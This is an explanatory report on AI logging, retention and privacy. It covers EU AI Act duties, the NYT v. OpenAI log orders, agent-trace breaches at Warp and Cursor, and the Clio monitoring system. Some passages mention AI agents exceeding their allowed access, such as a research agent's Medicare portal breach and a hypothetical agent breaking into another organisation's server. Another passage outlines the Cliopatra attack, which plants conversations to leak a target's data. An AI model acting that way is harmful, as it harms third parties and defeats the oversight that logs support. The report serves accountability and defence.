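They illustrate this with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could look up the technical details that a trace like the refund agent's would hold, as well as who had approved the model's release and on what conditions. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that these records, like those in the refund case, would not prove what caused the bad advice, so the bank would still have to interview staff and study the conversation.

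The proposal also covers records split between companies. A model's developer could give the bank a signed reference to an entry in the developer's log, with the model's version and a few hashes. An auditor could then confirm that the two logs match without seeing the developer's confidential data.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small software library to show that the idea is practical. It stores a hash chain in an ordinary file and reports the first entry that does not fit. The library deposits nothing with an outside party, so its check would not detect that somebody had cut the chain short or completely rebuilt it. A company that expects disputes would have to add outside deposits.

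Getting people to write candid entries is harder. If a manager at a carmaker had signed a waiver allowing driver assistance on roads that the manual excluded, the victims' lawyers would have shown it to the jury. A company's own lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody wrote one. The proposed format can require a logged approval before any release, which would at least give investigators the approver's name. It cannot ensure that the stated reason is honest, and a company that expects to be sued has little incentive to adopt the format voluntarily.

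## The EU AI Act: logging duties and the standards behind them

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in logging, monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents. Deployers must also keep logs. In July 2026, days before most of these duties were due to begin, the EU postponed the logging rules by a year or more.

### Which systems count as high-risk

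Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system built for one of these uses is normally high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts documents for a person to read, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Providers cannot claim the exemption for systems that profile individuals, which include almost any program that scores loan applicants.

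AI that has a safety function in a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if EU law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. A sepsis model sold in the EU as a medical device would probably qualify. Cars have their own safety rules, so the Act's logging duties would not have applied to George McGee's Tesla even in Europe. Some borderline cases are unsettled because the European Commission's guidelines on classification are a draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

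The shop's refund agent would normally fall outside the high-risk rules as well, so those rules would not require the shop to keep the trace that revealed the expired holiday page.

### Recording events and keeping the records

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, gives three purposes for these logs: identifying situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification of the system, supporting the provider's post-market monitoring, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use. Article 12 does not specify which fields most of these systems must log, and it does not require the log to be tamper-evident.

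The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could use these fields to find the picture, the database and the officers who confirmed the match. The fields would help much less if the system had failed to recognise a wanted person, because the police need not keep images that produced no match. Discarding those images also protects the privacy of everyone else who walked past the camera.

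Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Control largely depends on where the software runs. A provider that hosts the model will hold most of the logs, while a deployer that runs the model on its own servers may hold all of them.

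The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the required period. Disputes can take much longer than six months. The lawyers in the Tesla case recovered the data about five years after the crash.

Deployers also have to monitor the system, following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The quality of this monitoring will depend heavily on the instructions. If a provider tells a hospital to watch only for crashes and error messages, the hospital could follow the instructions and never notice that the model was missing more cases.

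### Monitoring after sale and reporting incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its systems perform after sale, according to a written plan. Article 12 supports this monitoring, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* interprets that support as including drift detection. The Commission was supposed to impose a template for the plan, but the July 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Until then, it is hard to know whether a plan that tests only a model's inputs would be good enough.

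Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these deadlines, which run from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries) | 2 days |
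| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must report sooner if it has established that its system probably caused the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. Article 73 would not have covered OpenAI's research agent in the Medicare case, but a company with a similar duty could not wait, as OpenAI did, for a full account before reporting.

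The Act required the European Commission to explain the reporting rules by 2 August 2025. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out eight weeks late, with several passages still blank, and no final version seems to have followed. The draft counts a significant drop in accuracy as a possible incident or malfunction, but the provider has to report the drop only if it leads to serious harm. A deployer that identifies a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

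Article 73 forbids a provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it has first informed the authorities. In its draft, the European Commission suggests that this should cover modifying log files, overwriting training data and disabling monitoring tools. The provider does not need the authorities' permission, so it can make an urgent repair once it has informed them, though it would be sensible to copy the logs first.

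### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The new dates are as follows.

| Articles | Duty | Annex III uses, such as credit | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|---|
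| 12, 19, 26 | Build in logging, keep logs, monitor use | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 72, 73 | Monitor after sale, report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's page *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. However, the two articles seem to bind hardly anyone yet, because the article that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed chapter. The Omnibus also exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, including every high-risk system on sale in December 2026, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A regulator might read the law differently, but a provider with a serious incident today would have a good argument that Article 73 does not require it to report the incident.

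The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cutoff date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore start using a credit model in November 2027 and never have to add Article 12 logging. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant change. If it does, a bank with a drifting model would have a reason not to retrain it.

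Since August 2025, a separate rule has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The rule applies whether or not anyone has built a high-risk system on the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also concerns the most capable models. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a breach like the one at the Medicare portal would probably not count. SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 12's logging duty. At the federal level, Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,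 had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, those standards could cover internal tests and training runs like those behind the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, but the commitments are voluntary.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Article 12 doesn't give engineers enough detail to know what to write in the log. Two draft standards are meant to help. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general, while prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft) is a European standard written for the AI Act that covers logging among other topics.

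StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* explains that ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use alongside a risk management system. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), by a German engineering association, outlines the draft as it stood in December 2025. The system should write log entries during normal operation, during automatic checks of its performance or safety, and when a person intervenes. The entries should cover:

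- errors, with their severity and context
- what the system did about an error, such as retrying, switching to a fallback or alerting somebody
- times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers

Much of this list concerns errors, but a credit model that wrongly refuses somebody will usually run without a technical error. A provider that recorded errors in detail and ordinary decisions only briefly would have little evidence about the decisions people are most likely to dispute.

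The draft offers a sample data structure but does not require a particular format. It therefore suits systems as different as a lift and a chatbot, but two systems that follow it may have no field names in common. An investigator who has to join a provider's log to a deployer's would still need something like the OpenTelemetry conventions.

The European standard connects this general advice to the Act. According to VDE, it covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what the provider and the deployer each need for monitoring, what to put in the instructions for use, and special rules for biometric systems. The international standard supplies the technical content, and an annex to the European standard matches its clauses to the law. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that this division of work follows a 1991 agreement between the international and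 European standards bodies to avoid writing the same standard twice.

That annex matters because a provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The standard remains voluntary, but following it is much safer than inventing an approach and defending it later.

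No provider can rely on this for logging yet. Voting on the international draft ran until 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). By June, that text had reached the final draft stage, while prEN 18229-1 had only reached public consultation, and Smith stressed that neither was finished. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still lists the German version of the international text as a final draft. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described the Act's standards and their citation in the Official Journal as still to come, and there is no sign that either logging standard has been cited since.

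Readers generally have to pay for the drafts. DIN's publisher sells the international draft, and the free preview ends after the cover pages. Most of Smith's comparison of the two drafts is also limited to paying subscribers. Article 12 is free to read, but a refused loan applicant would have to buy the standards to find out what adequate logging should look like.

### A refused loan application

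In this invented example, a software company (the provider) releases a credit-scoring system in January 2028 and sells it to a bank (the deployer). On 3 March, the system gives a loan applicant 540 points. The bank requires 580, so it refuses the loan. On 10 October, the applicant asks why.

| Record | Who holds it | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to the model, model version, score and time | Bank | Set by financial services law |
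| Log of the calculation on the provider's servers | Software company | Six months |
| Technical documentation, including test results and a description of the training data | Software company | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| The 580-point rule and any review by a loan officer | Bank | Set by the bank's own rules and other laws |

The period in the first row differs from the usual six months because Article 26 requires banks to keep these logs with the records they already keep under financial services law. If the bank had built the system itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and Article 19 would apply the same rule to the log of the calculation.

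The software company could have deleted its log on 3 September, five weeks before the applicant asked her question. If the bank had stored only the score, it could show that the model produced 540 but might not be able to explain how. The bank's contract should therefore have required the company to send a breakdown with every score.

Suppose it did, and the breakdown reads as follows:

600 (starting score) + 10 (income) − 25 (only 14 months at current address) − 45 (missed card payment) = 540

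Anyone with the same version of the model and the same data can repeat the calculation and test changes to it. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 585 and the bank would have approved the loan, but removing only the deduction for the address would have given 565, which is still too low. These calculations reconstruct the decision and give the applicant a useful explanation. Article 86 of the Act gives the applicant a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and this breakdown would probably meet most of that requirement.

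It does not justify the refusal. The missed payment may belong to somebody else with the same name, which the bank can check only with the credit bureau that reported it. The bank would also have to show that people who have moved recently are less likely to repay. For that it needs the repayment histories of thousands of borrowers, and it has none for the people it refused. Hospitals that act on sepsis alerts have a similar gap in their records.

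The log of one refusal also cannot show whether the system treats a group unfairly. Say the bank refuses 30% of applicants overall but 36% of those from one district. With the same power and significance level as in the earlier example of a model's falling test scores, the bank needs about 500 applications from the district to detect this difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.36 × 0.64) / (0.36 − 0.30)² ≈ 500

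(The formula needs only the district's own variation, because the bank has far more applications from everywhere else.) If 50 people a month apply from the district, collecting enough data takes ten months. A software company that deleted its logs after six months would have only 300 applications and could easily miss the difference. If it did find a difference, it would still have to check whether lower incomes or larger loans explained it.

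To test for ethnic discrimination, the bank would need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally makes hard to collect or use. The Digital Omnibus allows deployers as well as providers to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only when no other data would suffice, but it does not require them to check for bias.

The bank and the software company would not have to report this refusal as a serious incident, even if it was wrong. The draft guidance limits reports about fundamental rights to serious interference on a large scale, and gives the example of a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Financial companies already have to report major computer failures under another EU law, so under the AI Act the draft would require them to report only serious, large-scale interference with fundamental rights. Reporting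 a discriminatory model will therefore depend on someone having compared thousands of decisions.

### Can a useless log satisfy the law?

Critics say Article 12 is too vague. The appliedAI Institute acknowledges that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The software company might log only when the scoring system started, when it stopped and which error codes it produced. For 3 March, that log would show that the system ran all day without a fault.

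Such a log would arguably break the law, because it could hardly help anyone identify a risk. But the company assesses the risks itself, and the Act does not require an outside body to assess a stand-alone credit system before it goes on sale. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment. A regulator might therefore not see the log until after a complaint. The reporting duty has a similar weakness. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious, which determines whether the provider has to report it.

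Defenders of the wording can reply that no single list of fields would suit a lift, a hiring tool and a credit model. The appliedAI Institute recommends that providers start from the system's purpose, identify situations that could cause harm, and then decide which events would reveal each one and whether logging them is worth the cost. The credit system's provider would have reason to log the source and date of each item, because a credit bureau could supply wrong data, and where applicants live, because the system could be unfair to a district. A provider that did this conscientiously would have a much better log than one that filled in a generic list.

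This is a good reason not to prescribe the same log fields for every system, but it doesn't explain why the law sets no minimum for what the logs must make possible. Lawmakers did write a specific list for face recognition. They could also have required that somebody be able to reconstruct any decision a system helps make about a person, for as long as that person can challenge it. This rule would work for both hiring and credit without naming any fields, and the European standard could still include it.

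The rule would also be easy to test, because a regulator could pick ten old refusals at random and ask the bank to reproduce each score. A bank that had kept the inputs, the breakdowns and the model version could probably do this in an afternoon, but one that had kept only start times and error codes could not reproduce any. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

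## The New York Times v. OpenAI: the privacy cost of keeping logs

The records a bank would need to explain why it refused a loan also describe the applicant's income, debts and home. Chatbot conversations can reveal far more, and outsiders can obtain stored conversations through a lawsuit or a security breach.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling them together. The news publishers say that ChatGPT presents so much of their content that people read it there instead of paying for it. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, the publishers also wanted deleted conversations because these might show users doing this.

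### The order to keep deleted chats

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who decides disputes over evidence in the case, turned down the publishers' first request in January 2025. However, she suggested that users who had heard about the lawsuit might delete conversations to hide what they had done, and she asked why OpenAI couldn't set such data aside in anonymous form. By May, the publishers had persuaded her that the number of deleted conversations was significant. In her order of 13 May, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, she told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

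LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025) reports that the order, as first issued, applied to temporary chats and answers sent through OpenAI's API, among other products. OpenAI told customers in June that the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as business customers of the API who had no zero-data-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities.

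OpenAI (2025) objected the next day in a letter to the judge, writing that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. The judge refused to change her mind, and OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. Its appeal, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), argued that no evidence justified such a sweeping order. Stein rejected it on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

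That inference seems wrong for most deletions. Somebody who gets around a paywall has little reason to fear a lawsuit against OpenAI, and somebody who asks about a rash or a divorce has an obvious reason to delete the chat. But the publishers needed only some of the deleted chats to be relevant, and nobody could check whether a chat was relevant once OpenAI had deleted it.

OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The company resumed removing deleted chats within 30 days, but it still had to keep the data it had already preserved. A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore got much less privacy than one who did so in October.

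### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read ordinary logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million instead, but then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

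A search would have protected the privacy of almost everyone in the sample. But OpenAI would have designed it, and a search for the publishers' names or exact sentences could miss an answer that closely paraphrased an article. The publishers also could not have told how common copying was, since 2,000 matches would be 0.01% of 20 million conversations but 10% of 20,000. Wang considered conversations without copied text relevant too, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

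On privacy, she relied on three safeguards. The sample was at most about 0.2% of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would remove identifying details from it, and a protective order would limit who could see the logs and how they could use them. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she answered that it still had not shown how users' privacy was at risk with those measures in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

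Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. OpenAI complied. It says it masked private information and that its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

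The other 2026 developments in the case have little to do with the logs. The court dismissed some of the Times's claims in August, and by October outside groups had filed briefs on whether training a model counts as fair use. In its account, OpenAI does not say what, if anything, the publishers found in the 20 million conversations, so it is hard to judge whether the search justified the loss of privacy.

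OpenAI had an interest in withholding the logs from its opponents, whatever it thought about privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who says a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. This is partly fair, since OpenAI could hand over 20 million conversations only because it had stored them. But many users want to return to their old chats and would complain if these vanished after a month.

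### Why removing a name is not enough

In this invented example, a company removes every name, email address and phone number from its logs. One message still reads: "I teach chemistry in Marlow Bridge and have three-year-old twins. I've just been diagnosed with epilepsy. Do I have to tell the head before I next drive the school minibus?"

Suppose the town has 60,000 people, and 20 of them teach chemistry. Only a few births in a hundred produce twins, and most of the teachers won't have a three-year-old, so the description very probably fits one person. A colleague would recognise her and learn about her illness. A stranger could probably find her from the schools' staff pages and a family photograph on social media.

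The company could remove the town too, but the teacher may have mentioned it in another conversation. In many logs, a code replaces each user's name so that analysts can follow one person's use over time. Anyone with the logs can use that code to collect the town from one chat, the twins from a second and the diagnosis from a third.

Removing the job, the family and the illness would protect her much better. A copyright lawyer who wants to know whether ChatGPT copied an article would have little need for those details. But someone investigating whether the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice would need the illness and the minibus, so no single way of anonymising a log works for every purpose.

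*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary on the ruling, dismisses both the de-identification and the protective order as nonsense. It is right about de-identification, because people can trace parts of almost any large "anonymised" dataset back to individuals. But it seems too harsh on the protective order, since lawyers and their experts have no reason to identify individual users and would risk punishment if they did. The greater danger is that someone not bound by the order steals a copy.

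### Stolen traces at Warp and Cursor

Such thefts happened several times in autumn 2026. Warp makes a program that developers use to direct AI agents that write and test code. On 23 October, the company discovered that attackers had exploited one of the vendors its systems depend on. The material at risk included agent traces and telemetry (data about how people used the product).

Warp's founder, Zach Lloyd, said about 1% of users might be affected, according to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Vendor Attack Exposed AI Agent Logs and Telemetry* (2026), which relays a report by the security news site BleepingComputer. Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users. Antipov's *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (2026), published by the Russian security site SecurityLab, therefore estimates that about 8,000 people might be affected, though it notes there are no exact figures. Lloyd said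 Warp detected the operation within hours. The company notified the users it believed were affected, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and informed the police.

Warp did not say whether the exposed records included source code, prompts or credentials. Customers need these details most, because an exposed password should be changed immediately, while a record of when an agent ran requires little action. Warp also did not name the vendor. It said a swarm of AI agents seemed to have carried out the attack, but it published no technical evidence.

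A similar theft at Cursor, another coding tool, shows how much damage a few careless traces can do. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes the following chain:

1. An attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a vendor that trains and runs models.
2. The key opened a store of coding agents' traces, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was permitted to use for training. The attacker copied data from it.
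3. A small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had redacted. With these, the attacker got into some of Cursor's office software and reached archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to plant malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. They stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

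The traces came from fewer than 0.05% of users, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed. These small percentages don't measure the harm well, because one working credential was more useful to the attacker than thousands of ordinary traces. Most of the traces were at least ten months old, so the attacker would have found far fewer if Cursor had deleted them after six months.

The document and notes app Notion also lost data through Fireworks. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces, and that most of the transcripts were unattributable. This gives users some protection, but a company can't warn people that an intruder has read their transcripts if it can't tell whose transcripts they are.

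### Keeping less and still monitoring

The simplest protection is redaction, in which software removes sensitive text before it reaches the log. Warp's *Secret Redaction* page describes a feature that looks for patterns, such as the typical format of an access key, and removes any match before sending the text to Warp's servers or a model provider. Users have to switch it on, although it applies automatically for Enterprise customers, according to Warp's *Security overview*. Pattern matching works well for keys with a fixed format, but it won't catch a password that someone describes in ordinary words.

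Redaction can preserve the links between records. The software can replace an email address with a code computed from the address and a secret key, so that the same address always gets the same code. An analyst can then see that one address appears in 400 requests without learning whose it is. The key is needed because an intruder could otherwise compute the codes for a list of known addresses and look for matches.

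Operators can also delete most records quickly and keep only suspicious ones for longer. According to the Claude Code documentation, Anthropic normally keeps business customers' Claude Code data for 30 days. It keeps consumers' data for 30 days too, or for five years if they let Anthropic use it to improve its models. An operator with a 30-day limit can keep a conversation for longer if a detector flags it or a customer complains about it, but will lose the records of any problem that nobody notices in time. Operators also can't shorten some retention periods, such as the six-month minimum that EU law will require for high-risk systems.

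The operator can protect the records that remain by encrypting them and storing the keys on another system, so an intruder who copies the storage cannot read them. The operator can also give each customer a separate key and delete it when the customer leaves, which makes every backup copy of that customer's text unreadable at once. An access log then records who used which key, when and why. If an investigator normally opens ten conversations a day, an alert at 100 would expose a stolen staff account fairly quickly. These measures would not have helped Cursor much if the vendor had needed the keys to do its work, because whoever stole the vendor's access might have got the keys too.

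Limits on staff access have their own cost, as Anthropic found when they slowed its diagnosis of Claude's faults in 2025.

The strictest option is a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider processes a request, returns the answer and stores neither. The provider can still count requests and tokens and run automatic filters on the text as it passes through. But if a filter misses something, the provider can't review the text later, which is why Anthropic could not see what users of one research platform were asking Claude in the 2026 distillation campaigns.

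Providers have begun to make exceptions for this reason. Zed, which makes a code editor, says on its *AI Privacy* page that its agreements with model providers require zero retention except for certain models with "safety retention", including Anthropic's "Covered Models". Customers who chose a product for its zero-retention promise should check whether the promise covers the model they use. If it does, they may need to keep their own log, since nobody else will have one if an agent makes a serious mistake.

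### Clio: studying conversations in groups

Much monitoring concerns patterns across many conversations, so nobody has to read individual ones. In December 2024, Anthropic published *Clio*, a paper by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues about a system that finds such patterns automatically. It works in five steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
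2. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. Claude reads examples from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any that might identify somebody.
5. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing code" and move down to something like "fixing errors in web pages".

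The team tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, the team had a model grade how much private information remained after each stage, and it found practically none in the final descriptions. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figure, because a Claude model was grading the work of other Claude models and could miss the same private information they missed.

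Clio also helped with security by exposing a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, though no single conversation looked like a violation. It can't help much with a lone attacker, whose few conversations would fall below the minimum group size. For safety investigations, Anthropic let authorised staff trace results back to accounts, which gives up some of the privacy protection so that they can act on what Clio finds.

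Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. Other researchers have examined Clio's privacy more critically. *Urania* (2025), by a team mostly at Google, rebuilt this kind of system with differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness so that no single conversation can noticeably change the output. This gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on a model to leave out private information, but the descriptions lose some detail.

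*Cliopatra* (2026) showed why a guarantee may be necessary. The attacker planted conversations designed to be grouped with a target's and to bring the target's details into the group's description. In tests on artificial medical chats, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the person's medical history 39% of the time. The minimum group size offers little protection against this attack because the attacker can supply the other members of the group.

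Even a perfectly private summary can't replace a log when something goes wrong. Clio could have shown the online shop that many customers were asking for late refunds, but not which document had misled the agent on 1 November.

### Thirty days or a year

Suppose a company's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, some of which trigger an agent. One day the agent breaks into another organisation's server, and the company finds out 54 days later, which is the longest OpenAI could have taken to discover the Medicare breach. An intruder might also copy everything in the company's own log store. The table compares four retention policies.

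| Policy | Records of the break-in on day 54 | Conversations an intruder could read |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for 30 days | None; deleted 24 days earlier | 300,000 |
| Keep everything for 90 days | Complete | 900,000 |
| Keep everything for a year | Complete | 3,650,000 |
| Keep text for 30 days, tool calls for a year and the 1% of conversations that are flagged for a year | Tool calls; text only if a detector flagged the conversation | 333,500 |

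With a 30-day limit, the company could still search the last month for similar break-ins, but it would already have deleted the records it needed to reconstruct this one. It might not be able to confirm that its agent was responsible, because the victim's log would show the commands but probably not who had sent them.

A one-year limit solves that problem but exposes about 12 times as many conversations. That ratio falls if the intruder also goes unnoticed. Someone who spent 54 days in the log store, copying each new conversation as it arrived, would get 840,000 conversations under the 30-day limit and 4,190,000 under the one-year limit, about five times as many. Short retention therefore protects best when the company also monitors access to its logs.

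The last policy in the table looks like the best compromise for most companies. The tool calls would show which server the agent contacted, when, and with what command, which is enough to confirm the break-in and warn the victim. They would not show why the agent acted, because the text that prompted it would be gone. Tool calls can also contain passwords and customers' details, as Cursor's traces did, so a company that keeps them for a year should spend most of its redaction effort on them.

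Deciding whether to keep logs is much easier for training and test runs that involve no customers, such as the one behind the Medicare breach. OpenAI could keep that run's logs for years, though it would have to protect any data the agent had copied from the server.
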